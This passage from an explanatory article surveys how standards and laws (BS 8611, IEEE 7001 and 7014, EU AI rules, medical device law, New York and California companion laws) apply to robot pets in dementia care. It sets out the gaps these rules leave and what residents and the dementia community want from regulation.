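BS 8611, a British guide to the ethical design of robots first published in 2016, comes closest to addressing the worries about robot pets. It recommends that designers look for ethical hazards the same way they look for physical ones, and its examples include deception and addiction to robots. IEEE, an international association of engineers, has published standards on transparency in autonomous systems (IEEE 7001) and on systems that imitate empathy (IEEE 7014).

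Companies can ignore all of these standards unless a law or a contract requires them to comply, so large buyers have more power than they may realise. A local authority that runs 40 nursing homes could refuse to buy any robot cat whose maker hadn't assessed the risk of deception, or whose meow staff couldn't switch off.

Here is roughly how the main rules apply to three kinds of robot:

| Rule | Simple robot cat | Paro | Talking companion robot |
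|---|---|---|---|
| Medical device law (US and EU) | Only if sold as a treatment | Yes | Only if sold as a treatment |
| EU ban on exploiting vulnerability | Probably not | Unclear | Yes, if significant harm is likely |
| EU duty to disclose AI | Probably not | Unclear | Yes, unless obvious |
| New York and California companion laws | No | No | Probably, if it keeps up a relationship |
| BS 8611 and IEEE standards | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary |

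### What no rule covers

These rules apply least to the robots that homes can most easily afford. None requires anyone to tell a resident that a simple robot cat isn't alive, or to remind her after she forgets. None limits how long she spends with it, or requires a company to warn owners before discontinuing a model that some of them depend on.

These rules also don't stop a home from using a robot in place of a carer. General care standards may help a little. One Irish care professional said the national inspectorate expects homes to offer activities, and thought robot pets would be very good ones. But that expectation could just as easily encourage a home to hand out robot cats and count them as activities. Japan's minimum staffing rule protects better against robots replacing carers than any of the rules about robots, though it was not written with robot pets in mind.

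People affected by dementia seem to want more regulation. *Designing user centered policy for social robotics* (2026) reports a consultation in which members of the dementia community asked for clear and consistent rules and said governments and the health sector should take most of the responsibility. They also wanted policies to prioritize cost and access. Classifying every robot cat as a medical device might bring better evidence and reporting, but it would also raise the price. Requiring a separate switch for each sound would cost manufacturers very little. Requiring a minimum number of staff on the evening shift would help residents whether or not they had a robot cat.
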